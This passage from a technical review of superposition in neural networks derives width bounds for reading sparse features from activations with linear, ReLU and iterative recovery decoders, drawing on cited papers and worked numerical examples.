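The vectors u and v are perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ, so bᵢ · aⱼ equals cᵢ · cⱼ, and all readings are the same as with the original vectors. But for λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees), and so do any two readout directions. Each feature's direction is almost perpendicular to its readout direction, with a cosine of 0.1. The large component that all features share doesn't affect the readings because it is perpendicular to every readout direction.

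The example also bears on sparse autoencoders, which learn separate encoder and decoder weights for each feature. Researchers have disagreed about which weights give a feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues point out that a feature can have one direction for writing and another for reading.

This arrangement needs long vectors. If we shorten the feature directions in the example to length 1, the readout directions must have length 10, and they amplify any noise in the activation tenfold. Garg and colleagues show that limiting the lengths rules out such cases. If no feature or readout vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's direction and its readout direction is at least (1 − ε)/γ². For γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.99, and different features have a cosine of at most about 0.15. This upper limit rises quickly with the tolerance ε. It is about 0.55 for ε = 0.1, and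 for ε = ½ it no longer restricts the angles between features.

### On-off features, biases and activation functions

Many features are either present or absent, such as whether a text is a question, and a layer may only need to tell which, without recovering an accurate value. Garg and colleagues therefore consider readouts where the reading for each feature i must exceed a cutoff tᵢ exactly when that feature is active. They state that, for k < √m, making this work on every input with at most k active features again requires a width at least of order (k² / log k) · log(m/k).

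The proof is similar. We can scale the readouts so that each responds to its own feature with exactly 1. The cutoff must then be below 1 to detect feature i when it is alone, and it can't be negative, because an input with no active features gives a reading of 0. If the width is too small, the readout for some feature i responds to k other features with the same sign, each with magnitude above 1/(k − 1). If the responses are positive, activating all k features raises the reading above 1, so the inactive feature i is wrongly detected. If they are negative, activating k − 1 of them along with feature i lowers the reading below 0, so feature i is missed.

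The published proof uses the slightly lower level 1/k and writes out only the positive case, but the change affects only the constant. Its use of Alon's theorem also requires m to exceed about 4k³, which is stricter than k < √m. With 50 active features, m must exceed about 500,000, so the worked case with a million stored features qualifies.

The same near-quadratic bound applies to a readout with a bias and a ReLU, which is a single layer of ordinary artificial neurons. A bias only moves the cutoff, and an activation function that never decreases can't reverse the order of two readings. So if no cutoff separates the active cases from the inactive ones before these steps, none does afterwards. The theorem doesn't cover decoders with two or more layers, which Garg and colleagues leave for further work.

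### From k to k²: interference that adds up

When 50 features are active in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference on a reading is about 0.11, because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. An adversary who knows the dictionary can prevent this cancellation. Among a million random directions, the 50 that align best with a given feature overlap with it by about 0.064 on average. Activating them together gives that inactive feature a reading of about 3.2, far above the reading of 1 expected for an active feature.

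The eight best-aligned features are enough to cause an error, because together they give a reading of about 0.57, which is above a cutoff of one half. A random set of 50 features would contain all eight with a probability of about 2 in 10³⁵, so this case matters for a guarantee that covers every input but not for one that covers only typical inputs.

For general k, the best-aligned features have overlaps of roughly √(2 log(m/k)/d), and k of them add up to k times that. Random interference has a spread of only √(k/d). With a cutoff at one half, the two cases require

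typical inputs: d > 8k log(m − k)

every input: d > about 8k² log(m/k)

For the worked case, this is about 5,500 dimensions against about 200,000.

Li and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their pair-detecting units, each of which adds the matched-filter readings of its two features and compares the sum with 1.5. When k grows and log k is small compared with log m, a random dictionary works for every active set if the width is above some constant times k² log m. Below a smaller constant times k² log m, it fails on at least one active set. To prove the failure, they activate one feature of a pair together with the k − 1 other features that align best with the unit's readout direction. The unit then wrongly indicates that both features of the pair are active. The result applies to this readout, not to all decoders.

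They also consider an adversary who changes the activation vector directly. At widths safely above the typical-input threshold, a change of order 1 in length, in the right direction, is enough to cause an error, although the vector has length about √k. A readout can therefore be highly reliable on random inputs and still be quite fragile to changes chosen by an adversary.

The extra factor of k also follows from the order in which we choose the dictionary and the active set. Vompa fixes the active set before drawing the dictionary, which gives the earlier bound of 2k ln(2m/δ)/ε². To make one dictionary work for all active sets, we can divide the permitted failure probability δ among them. This adds the logarithm of the number of active sets to the logarithm in the bound. The added term is about k ln(m/k), plus a term of order k, so the width gains a second factor of k. There are more than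 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 active features out of a million. With active values of 1, a tolerance of one half and a 1 percent failure probability, the width rises from about 7,650 to about 225,000 dimensions.

### Recovery theorems for a given dictionary

The results so far concern random dictionaries or the best possible ones, but a trained model has one particular dictionary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove theorems that apply to a given dictionary. They use the ReLU readout from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which reads each feature along its own direction. Features are either 0 or 1, and the readout succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features.

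Their theorem for random active sets assumes that each feature is active independently with the same probability, so that k features are active on average. The bias subtracts one half and the expected interference. The theorem takes a simple form for unit-length directions that form a tight frame, which means that they cover all directions of the space equally. If μ is the largest overlap between two of them, the readout succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

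k ≤ d · (1 / (8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6)

If μ is much smaller than 1/log m, the readout can therefore handle on the order of d/log m active features, as for random dictionaries. This condition is hard to meet at realistic sizes. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions and a failure probability of 1 percent, μ must be below 0.039. The largest overlap among a million random directions is about 0.11, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them, even though the matched filter works well on typical inputs. Even with the smallest possible μ, about 0.016, the theorem guarantees only 16 active features.

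For the worst case, Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact criterion. The cutoff for feature i must be at least as high as the largest interference that k other features can produce, which is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. It must also be lower than the smallest reading when feature i is active, which is 1 minus the sum of the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. A suitable cutoff exists exactly when

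sum of the k largest positive overlaps + sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps (in size) < 1

and the readout works for every input if this holds for every feature. In the earlier example with five directions in four dimensions, two of the fifth direction's overlaps of ½ already add up to 1, so the criterion fails for k = 2, as expected.

Checking the criterion takes only a table of dot products and some sorting, but the corresponding condition for L1 minimisation is hard to verify for a given dictionary. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives a related test that doesn't fix the readout in advance. For each feature, it solves one linear programme to compute a worst-case limit. A high enough limit certifies that some linear readout detects the feature with a margin.

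For random dictionaries with normally distributed entries, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how many active features this readout can always handle. At 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the bounds are 2 and 215, too far apart to be of much use. Applying the normal approximation directly to the exact criterion gives a limit of about 6, compared with about 62 for typical inputs.

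A carefully designed dictionary can do better if its directions form an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair has the same absolute overlap and that overlap is as small as possible. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that for such a frame with more than d + 1 vectors, the exact limit on the number of active features is half of √(d(m − 1)/(m − d)), apart from rounding. This is close to √d/2 when m is much larger than d, or about 32 active features at a width near 4,096. But these frames exist only for special combinations of d and m, and they never contain more than d(d + 1)/2 vectors. At the limit, m is therefore at most of order k⁴, so log(m/k) is at most a constant times log k, and the lower bound of Garg and colleagues reduces to order k². The frames achieve this, so the division by log k in that bound cannot simply be dropped.

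### Correlated features in language

The features in an ordinary text aren't independent of one another, even though nobody chooses them to defeat a readout. We can split the interference on an inactive feature into a systematic part, which is k times its average overlap with the active features, and a random part of about √(k/d). With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, an average overlap of 0.01 adds 0.5 to the reading. Individual overlaps between random directions are typically larger, about 0.016, but they have no preferred sign, so they mostly cancel. The systematic part exceeds the random part once the average overlap is above 1/√(kd), or about 0.002 here. So a slight tendency for features that occur together to point towards the same inactive feature would have much the same effect as an adversary choosing the features.

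Training can also make interference less harmful than in the random case. A guarantee for every sparse input covers combinations of features that never appear in text, and a model can restrict its largest overlaps to those combinations. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which could share dimensions because they almost never occur together and the context makes clear which one is meant. If most large overlaps are of this kind, interference on the worst input that can occur in text is much smaller than on the worst possible sparse input.

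Features that often occur together are a harder case. In toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features tend to receive orthogonal directions, which would keep their interference low. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports a different arrangement in small networks trained on more realistic correlations, including data from internet text. Features that occur together had similar directions, and their interference helped reconstruct the input. This was especially common when the network had few dimensions and when training penalised large weights. The two arrangements can coexist, and there is not yet a complete theory of when each dominates.

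Helpful interference works like a guess based on which features usually occur together, so it can be wrong. If "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", the reading becomes more accurate in most texts that mention December but less accurate in a text about year-end tax deadlines. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the readout has to recover a feature without its usual companions. A readout that relies on such correlations is therefore most likely to fail on rare combinations.

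In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap between concepts predicts errors in language models. They estimated one or more directions for each concept from residual-stream activations, after subtracting the averages of large clusters such as prompt types. For each combination of concepts, they summed the absolute cosines between each direction and all the others, divided by the number of directions, and took the largest result as the interference score. The score requires only examples of the separate concepts, so they could make predictions without running the model on the combination.

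The first experiments used small transformers trained on SCAN, a synthetic set of commands that combine actions such as "jump" with modifiers such as "left" and "twice". The training data covered between 4 and 80 percent of the distinct commands. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the highest interference scores and rose almost steadily as commands with lower scores were included. In larger language models, the angles between concepts also predicted errors on questions that require combining two facts and on factual questions in different languages.

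This is evidence that real inputs include combinations with harmful overlap, but it doesn't show that they come close to the worst case. The experiments didn't vary the angles to test whether the errors changed with them, and concepts with similar directions may be hard to combine for other reasons. The score also uses absolute cosines, so it doesn't distinguish interference that adds up from interference that cancels. It covers only the concepts involved in the task, whereas the worst-case inputs in the proofs can also cause false readings of unrelated features.

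For ordinary text, the k² requirement is therefore probably too pessimistic, while the typical-input threshold may be too optimistic for groups of related features. The worst case matters more when someone deliberately searches for failures. Lu and colleagues propose building difficult test sets this way, by measuring the model's directions and then choosing combinations of concepts.

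## Improving a single-step readout with corrected directions, a bias and a ReLU

Two changes could improve the matched filter without solving for all the active features together. The first is to use readout directions that differ from the feature directions, which can avoid some interference. This gains very little when features greatly outnumber dimensions and their directions resemble random ones. The second is to add a bias followed by a ReLU, which can remove small false readings. This greatly reduces the average error, but the k² requirement for every input remains.

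### The minimum total overlap

However we arrange m unit directions in d dimensions, their squared overlaps add up to at least a fixed amount. To see this, take the m × m table AᵀA of all dot products between feature directions. Each diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal adds up to m, and so do the table's eigenvalues. At most d of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues equal m/d each, giving m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves

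sum of (aᵢ · aⱼ)² over all i ≠ j ≥ m(m − d)/d

A dictionary reaches this minimum exactly when it is a tight frame. Since the sum has m(m − 1) terms, the average squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest overlap is therefore at least the square root of this value, called the Welch bound.

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.01559. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√d, or 0.01563, so their total squared overlap is only 0.4 percent above the minimum set by the bound. Better spacing can reduce the largest overlaps, but it can hardly reduce the average interference between independent features. Because random directions are already this close to the minimum, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* argues that a trained dictionary's closeness to it is no evidence that training found an efficient arrangement.

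The same paper proves that the minimum also applies to separate readout directions bᵢ, as long as each has a dot product of exactly 1 with its own feature's direction aᵢ. The matrix of products bᵢ · aⱼ then still has a diagonal sum of m and a rank of at most d. The condition is necessary because shortening the readout vectors could otherwise make the interference as small as we like, while shrinking the signal by the same factor.

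### The best linear readout

The pseudoinverse is the linear readout with the smallest average squared error when the feature values are uncorrelated, have mean zero and vary equally. Its readout directions are

bᵢ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ

The pseudoinverse has a total squared error of m − d, in units of one feature's variance. No linear readout can do better, because the matrix of products bᵢ · aⱼ has rank at most d, and any matrix with rank at most d differs from the m × m identity by a total squared error of at least m − d. Shi and colleagues show that the matched filter's total error for a tight frame is m(m − d)/d, so the pseudoinverse reduces the error by a factor of m/d. This factor is 244 in the worked case with a million features.

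But when A is a tight frame, AAᵀ is m/d times the identity, so the pseudoinverse uses the same directions as the matched filter and multiplies every reading by d/m. An active feature's reading falls from about 1 to about 0.004. Interference shrinks by the same factor, which greatly reduces the total squared error because there are so many inactive features. Detection doesn't change, since a cutoff of 0.0025 on the new readings gives the same decisions as a cutoff of 0.62 on the old ones.

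For other dictionaries the directions do change. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives the best readout for feature i among those that respond to it with exactly 1. This readout is the pseudoinverse direction divided by the feature's leverage, hᵢ = aᵢ · (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ, and its squared responses to all other features sum to 1/hᵢ − 1. In signal processing, the Capon beamformer has long used the same formula to receive a signal from one direction while suppressing others.

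The leverages always add up to d, and in a large random dictionary they are all close to d/m. The corrected readout then lowers the interference variance by a fraction of about d/m, which is half when there are twice as many features as dimensions and 0.4 percent in the worked case. The matched filter's sharp threshold did not rule out better linear readouts that use the other features' directions, but on typical inputs the corrected readout would barely change that threshold.

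The correction matters much more when the dictionary is far from a tight frame. In the construction by Garg and colleagues, for example, any two features have a cosine of 0.9, so all feature directions share a large common component. The matched filter picks up this component from every active feature, whereas multiplying by (AAᵀ)⁻¹ almost eliminates it from the readout directions.

### Squared error and detection

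A ReLU readout with a cutoff c has a bias of −c. The bias also lowers the readings of active features, so we divide by 1 − c to bring their average back to 1. For the worked case of 50 active features out of a million in 4,096 dimensions, with random directions, the normal approximation gives:

| Readout | Total squared error per input | Inactive features with a positive output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 50 | none |
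| Matched filter without a cutoff | about 12,200 | about half a million |
| Pseudoinverse | 49.8 | about half a million |
| ReLU with cutoff 0.62 | about 4 | 0.01 |
| ReLU with cutoff 0.44 | about 2 | 34 |

Without a cutoff, the matched filter's squared error is more than 200 times that of guessing zero for every feature, yet with the cutoff of 0.62 the same readings identify all 50 active features on 98 percent of inputs. The best linear readout's error is only 0.4 percent lower than that of the all-zero guess. Adding the ReLU makes the error about 96 percent lower than the all-zero guess's, because it removes the small readings on inactive features that caused nearly all of the matched filter's error.

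A cutoff of 0.44 nearly minimizes squared error, but it lets through 34 inactive features on a typical input. Most of them have small outputs that add little squared error, and the lower cutoff distorts the active values less. A network trained on squared error may therefore learn a bias that is too weak for clean detection.

The training objective can also affect the dictionary itself. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports experiments with 400 small networks, up to 400 dimensions wide. In those trained on squared error, even the best linear readout left 19 to 32 times the minimum interference. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, came within 0.02 percent of the minimum. The paper also computed a worst-case limit on how many active features a linear readout can handle. This limit was 1 after training on squared error, but with the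 fourth power it rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as network width increased. All the networks were trained on one family of tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of a ReLU's advantage is the earlier one-dimensional code h = z₁ − z₂, with the ReLU estimates max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0). Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

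| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU estimates of z₁, z₂ | Best linear estimate of z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |
| only feature 1 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + ½ |
| only feature 2 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − ½ |
| both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |

The ReLU readout fails only when both features are active, and its error on each is then 1. Its average squared error per feature is therefore p², compared with a variance of p(1 − p), so the share of the variance it explains is

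R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 89 percent for p = 0.1 and approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer.

For a linear readout, the share of variance explained is the squared correlation between z₁ and h. The two features have the same variance v, so h has variance 2v. The covariance of z₁ and h is v, so the squared correlation is v²/(v · 2v) = ½ for every p. Making the features rarer doesn't help because h = −1 is as common as h = 1, and a linear estimate that rises for one must fall for the other. Above p = ⅓ the linear readout is better, because the ReLU readout explains less than half of the variance.

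Sharing the dimension is worthwhile only if it has a lower total error than storing one feature exactly and dropping the other. The shared code has a total error of 2p². If the readout always outputs 0 for the dropped feature, as in Shi and colleagues' comparison, the error from dropping it is p, so sharing is better when p is below ½. If the readout instead outputs the dropped feature's average, the error is p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below ⅓.

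The linear limit of one half applies to estimating a feature's value, not to detecting the feature. The best linear estimate of z₁ is p + h/2, and a cutoff halfway between its values at h = 0 and h = 1 detects feature 1 on the same inputs as the ReLU readout. A linear probe can therefore explain only half of a feature's variance even when the activation is almost always enough to tell whether the feature is present.

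### Three features in a plane

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise dot products of −½. If only one feature is active, with value t > 0, the matched filter reads t for that feature and −t/2 for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the readout recovers the feature exactly at any strength, without a bias.

With two active features, the result depends on their values. If both equal 1, the three readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU sets the −1 to zero, which leaves the right two features at half their true values. If the values are 1 and 0.2, the readings are 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, and the ReLU sets the weaker active feature to zero along with the inactive one.

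The activation still contains enough information to recover both. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three values leaves h unchanged. If feature values can't be negative and at most two features are active, the smallest value must be 0, so only one set of values fits h. To find it, we can subtract the lowest reading from all three and multiply the results by ⅔. For the readings 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, this gives the correct values of 1, 0.2 and 0. This works because it uses the differences between readings, whereas a ReLU acts on each reading separately.

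No such step helps when all three features are equally active, because h is then zero, just as it is when no feature is active. If the decoder outputs zero for every feature whenever h is zero, its error grows without limit as the features' common value rises.

### What the first toy models learned

The examples so far use arrangements chosen by hand, but Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that gradient descent also finds such arrangements. Their networks compressed the feature values z into h = Az and reconstructed them as ReLU(Aᵀh + b), using the same direction to store and read out each feature. Training could change the directions' lengths, and a length near zero meant that the network had dropped the feature. Each feature value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, weighted by a chosen importance for each feature.

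With two dimensions for five features, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were dense, it gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three, as a linear network would. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

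Elhage and colleagues attribute this to inputs with a single active feature, which dominate the loss when features are very sparse. On such inputs, the ReLU removes negative interference, so it adds nothing to the loss. With a negative bias, the ReLU also removes small positive interference. In the pentagon solutions, the bias was slightly negative, and the feature directions were slightly longer than 1 to compensate.

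To map the transitions, they trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. For each setting, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the results from the rest. The networks dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Calculating which arrangement has the lowest loss at each setting gave similar boundaries.

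They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at ½ because the features formed opposite pairs. Two features per dimension is also the most a network can store without positive overlap, since d dimensions can hold at most 2d directions with no positive dot products between them.

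To describe individual features, they defined the feature dimensionality

Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / sum over all j of (âᵢ · aⱼ)²

where âᵢ is aᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all others has dimensionality 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has ½. In the triangle it is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The trained features clustered at these fractions and at ¾ (tetrahedra), ⅖ (pentagons) and ⅜ (square antiprisms). Elhage and colleagues suspected that such tidy shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model.

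Shi and colleagues point out that Scherlis and colleagues define the same quantity as "feature capacity" and prove that its sum over all features is at most d. This quantity describes how features share the dimensions, not how well a decoder reads them. In the worked case, each of the million random directions has a dimensionality of about 0.004 regardless of how many features are active, but the matched filter works with 50 active features and fails with 500.

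### From a few features to thousands

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same type of network with 10,000 equally important features. In the main experiment, about 50 features were active at a time, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2. Although all features had identical statistics, narrow networks split them into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length. As the width increased, the first group grew until it contained every feature. Even the networks that dropped some features stored more features than they had dimensions.

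The transition reflects a trade-off between the error from dropping a feature and the error from storing it. Dropping a feature gives an error equal to its variance, which doesn't depend on the width. Storing it gives an error from interference, which grows with the number of active features and falls with the width. Guo and colleagues calculated the storage error by treating interference as normally distributed noise. When many features are active but they make up a small fraction of the total, the best bias is about −√(2 log(m/k)) standard deviations of this noise, which filters out nearly all false readings. The remaining error comes mainly from the bias distorting active features of different strengths. This calculation predicts a transition at a width of order k log(m/k), which matched the trained networks.

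Above the transition, the total error is roughly proportional to k² log(m/k)/d, so doubling the width halves it. Well below the transition, most of the error comes from dropped features and hardly depends on the width. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the networks gave the frequent ones a larger share of the dimensions and dropped the rare ones first. This lowered the error but increased the width needed to store every feature.

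Recovery decoders also need a width of order k log(m/k) to reconstruct every k-sparse input, but here that width only marks the point at which dropping features no longer reduces the average error. For a million features with 50 active, the estimate is about 500 dimensions, and the same approximation leaves about half of each feature's variance unexplained at that width. For the same numbers of features, the matched filter's sharp threshold for identifying the active ones is 3,243 dimensions.

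### Correlated features

All these calculations assume uncorrelated features, and the lower limit of m − d on the linear error depends on that assumption. If the feature values always lie in a d-dimensional subspace, the best linear readout reconstructs them exactly, even if m is much larger than d. Each feature's reading then comes partly from its own direction and partly from interference from correlated features.

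Elhage and colleagues found early signs of this. When the network had no room to keep the directions of two correlated features perpendicular, it placed them close together. With still less room, it merged the features into one that represented their average. It tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies richer correlations among the 10,000 most frequent words in a large sample of Wikipedia text, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each feature records whether one word occurs in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. Small ReLU networks compressed and reconstructed these features. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months occur together more often. A linear readout explained 98 percent of the variance of the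 month features, even though none of their directions were perpendicular.

The paper also explains why weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours this solution. Storing m features with directions of length 1 gives a total squared length of m, whereas projecting onto the d strongest patterns of correlation gives only d.

Words related to the Beatles illustrate how a network can combine helpful interference with a ReLU. The readout explained more than half of the variance for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames in context, but almost none when only one of these words was active without context. Related words raised the reading for "Beatles", while the ReLU and negative bias prevented most false readings in passages that had the context but not the word. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of test passages that contained "Beatles".

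Such words count as recovered if the test uses ordinary passages, but not if the network must be able to read each word in any combination. A feature count based on average reconstruction can therefore include some features that the network partly infers from others that tend to occur with them.

### Why the k² requirement remains

In the worked case, a ReLU reduced the squared error from about 50 to about 2. Garg and colleagues proved that a bias and an activation function do not remove the near-k² requirement. The two results are compatible because the theorem requires a correct decision on every input with up to k active features, whereas the squared error is an average over typical inputs.

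In the one-dimensional code with p = 0.01, both features are active on one input in 10,000. The readout always fails on such inputs, which hardly affects the average error but rules out a guarantee for k = 2.

At larger scale, a ReLU can remove negative interference without a downside, but with more than 2d features some overlaps must be positive, and only a bias can filter those. In the worked case, a bias of −0.62 removes almost all the interference on a typical input. But a bias strong enough to suppress the worst-case reading of about 3.2 would also suppress a feature active alone, whose reading is 1. The remaining option is to reduce the overlaps, which again requires a width of order k².

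## Recovery decoders that solve for the whole set of active features

A single-step readout treats interference as noise, but the interference on a reading depends only on the directions and values of the other active features. A decoder with access to the dictionary can estimate those values, subtract one feature's estimated contribution from the activation, and read the others more accurately. Recovery decoders do this either one feature at a time or for all features together. When features are stored linearly, a width of order k log(m/k) is then enough for every input, whereas linear readouts need a width of nearly k².

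### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Suppose a stream of width 4 has five features whose values can't be negative. The first four feature directions are the coordinate axes, and the fifth is a₅ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2), which has length 1. If the only active features are feature 1, with value 1, and feature 2, with value 0.5, then h = (1, 0.5, 0, 0). The matched filter's readings for the five features are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.6. Feature 5 is inactive but has a higher reading than feature 2, so keeping the two largest readings selects features 1 and 5, and any shared cutoff low enough to keep feature 2 also keeps feature 5.

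Orthogonal matching pursuit starts with the same readings but selects only the largest, which belongs to feature 1. Subtracting the best fit along a₁ leaves (0, 0.5, 0, 0). On this remainder, the reading for feature 2 is still 0.5, but the reading for feature 5 is only 0.2, because most of its earlier reading came from feature 1. The decoder therefore picks feature 2 and refits the values of both chosen features by least squares, which gives exactly 1 and 0.5 and leaves no remainder.

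Removing the strongest feature first is especially useful when activations are unequal. In the earlier case with one feature at 10 and 49 at 1, matching pursuit first finds and removes the strong feature, which reduces the spread of the interference on the other readings from about 0.19 to 0.11. Radio engineers call this method successive interference cancellation.

Matching pursuit's weakness is that it never removes a wrong pick from the set. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, then h = (1, 0, 1, 0) and the readout for feature 5 is 1.2, higher than for either active feature. Matching pursuit picks feature 5 first and feature 1 second, so a decoder that stops after two picks returns the wrong pair. A third pick would fix the error here by adding feature 3, because the refit then gives feature 5 a value of zero.

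### Iterative thresholding

Iterative hard thresholding updates all the estimates in every round:

new z = the k largest entries of z + Aᵀ(h − Az)

The term h − Az is the part of the activation that the current estimates don't explain, and Aᵀ reads it with a matched filter. Since z starts at zero, the first round is just a matched filter that keeps the k largest readings. In the first example above, with k = 2, the rounds go as follows:

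| Round | Estimates for features 1 to 5 before selection | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.6 | 1 and 5 |
| 2 | 0.76, 0.26, −0.48, −0.12, 0.2 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.19 | 1 and 2 |

The first round has the same error as the matched filter. The estimates for features 1 and 5 then add up to too much activation along the third axis, so the second round lowers the estimate for feature 5. By the third round the values are exact. Each round takes about as much computation as two matched filters, one to compute Az and one to read the remainder.

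A related algorithm, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), doesn't need k as an input. It moves every estimate towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero, rather than keeping a fixed number of entries. Its first round is also a matched filter with a threshold, apart from a scaling factor. That factor must be small when features greatly outnumber dimensions, or the updates will overshoot. For a random dictionary with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the standard choice is about 1/276, so ISTA needs many rounds. An accelerated version called FISTA needs fewer.

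### L1 minimisation and the Lasso

The most direct approach is to find the code z that satisfies Az = h with the fewest active features. This problem is NP-hard in general (Wainwright, 2006, *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*), so there is probably no efficient algorithm for all cases. L1 minimisation instead minimises the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations, which is a linear programme that standard software can solve.

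The five-feature example shows why this tends to give sparse answers. The codes that produce h = (1, 0.5, 0, 0) all have the form

(1 − 0.4t, 0.5 − 0.4t, −0.8t, −0.2t, t)

for some number t. Adding a small amount t of feature 5 saves 0.8t on features 1 and 2. But it costs t for feature 5 itself and another t for features 3 and 4, which have to cancel the parts of a₅ that h doesn't contain. The sum therefore rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + 1.2t. It also rises if t is negative, so the minimum is at t = 0, which is the true code. L1 minimisation also solves the case that misled matching pursuit, where the sum is 2 + 0.4t for small positive t.

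With noise, insisting on Az = h would force the decoder to explain the noise with features. The Lasso allows a mismatch and minimises

½‖h − Az‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

where λ sets the price of activation. ISTA converges to the solution of this problem. In the first example the Lasso returns 1 − λ and 0.5 − λ for the two active features and zero for the rest. The penalty thus lowers the active values, but refitting the selected features by least squares removes this bias.

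For h = (1, 0, 1, 0) and λ = 0.1, however, the Lasso returns 0.86 and 0.82 for the active features and a false 0.1 for feature 5. The false value equals λ, so it vanishes as λ goes to zero. Feature 5 gets this value because the part of a₅ that lies in the span of the active directions has coefficients 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. In general, with positive active values and no noise, the Lasso finds the right support only if the sum of these coefficients has absolute value at most 1 for every inactive feature. The active values must also be large enough that shrinkage doesn't set them to zero.

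### Restricted isometry and unique codes

No decoder can succeed on every input if two sparse codes produce the same activation. The usual condition for ruling this out is the restricted isometry property, which Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, apply to superposition. A dictionary has this property of order s with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

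for every code z with at most s nonzero values. In other words, storing a sparse code nearly preserves its length.

If the property holds at order 2k with δ below 1, two different codes z and z′ with at most k active features each always produce different activations. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero values, so the left-hand inequality requires A(z − z′) to have a positive length. In the five-feature dictionary, only combinations of all five directions add up to zero. Two different codes with two active features each differ in at most four features, so they can't produce the same activation.

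For unit-length directions, the smallest possible δ at order 2 is the coherence, which is the largest overlap between two feature directions. At a higher order s, the overlaps could all add up, so coherence alone guarantees only that δ is at most (s − 1) times the coherence. Keeping that bound small requires overlaps that shrink as 1/k, and so a width that grows as k², as with the matched filter. Random dictionaries can keep δ small at a much smaller width because their overlaps partly cancel.

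To see how much better, fix one code z. The chance that a random dictionary changes its squared length by more than a fraction δ is at most about exp(−cdδ²), where c is a constant. The guarantee has to cover roughly exp(k log(m/k)) possible supports, and for each support a grid of codes fine enough to represent all the others, which adds a term of order k to the exponent. The total chance of failure is therefore small once

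d ≥ C · k log(m/k) / δ²

for some constant C. The matched filter's failure probability had an extra k in the denominator of the exponent, which led to the k² requirement. That k is absent here because restricted isometry concerns the length of the whole activation and places no limit on the interference in each separate reading.

### Stability on every input

The same property guarantees that practical decoders find the unique code and tolerate small errors. According to results Vompa cites, L1 minimisation is stable if the order-2k constant is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41). The error in the recovered code is then at most a constant times the length of the noise, plus a term for any activity outside the k largest features.

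*Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing* (2008) gives a similar guarantee with explicit numbers. Under a restricted isometry condition of order 3k, with a constant below 1/8, the error after t rounds is at most

2⁻ᵗ‖z_k‖ + 5 (‖r‖ + ‖r‖₁/√k + ‖noise‖)

Here z_k contains the k largest feature values, r contains the rest, and ‖r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in r. The first term halves with every round, so ten rounds reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. The second term remains however long the algorithm runs.

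Vompa also cites a matching lower bound, so guarantees of this kind require a width of at least order k log(m/k), and a better algorithm could reduce only the constant.

The constant matters at realistic sizes. For 100 active features out of a million, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, but they set the unknown constant to 1. The sharper thresholds for L1 minimisation described below give about 1,300 dimensions for typical inputs and about 2,900 for every input. Both are below 4,096, so the researchers' conclusion that 4,096 dimensions are enough for recovery still holds for random dictionaries.

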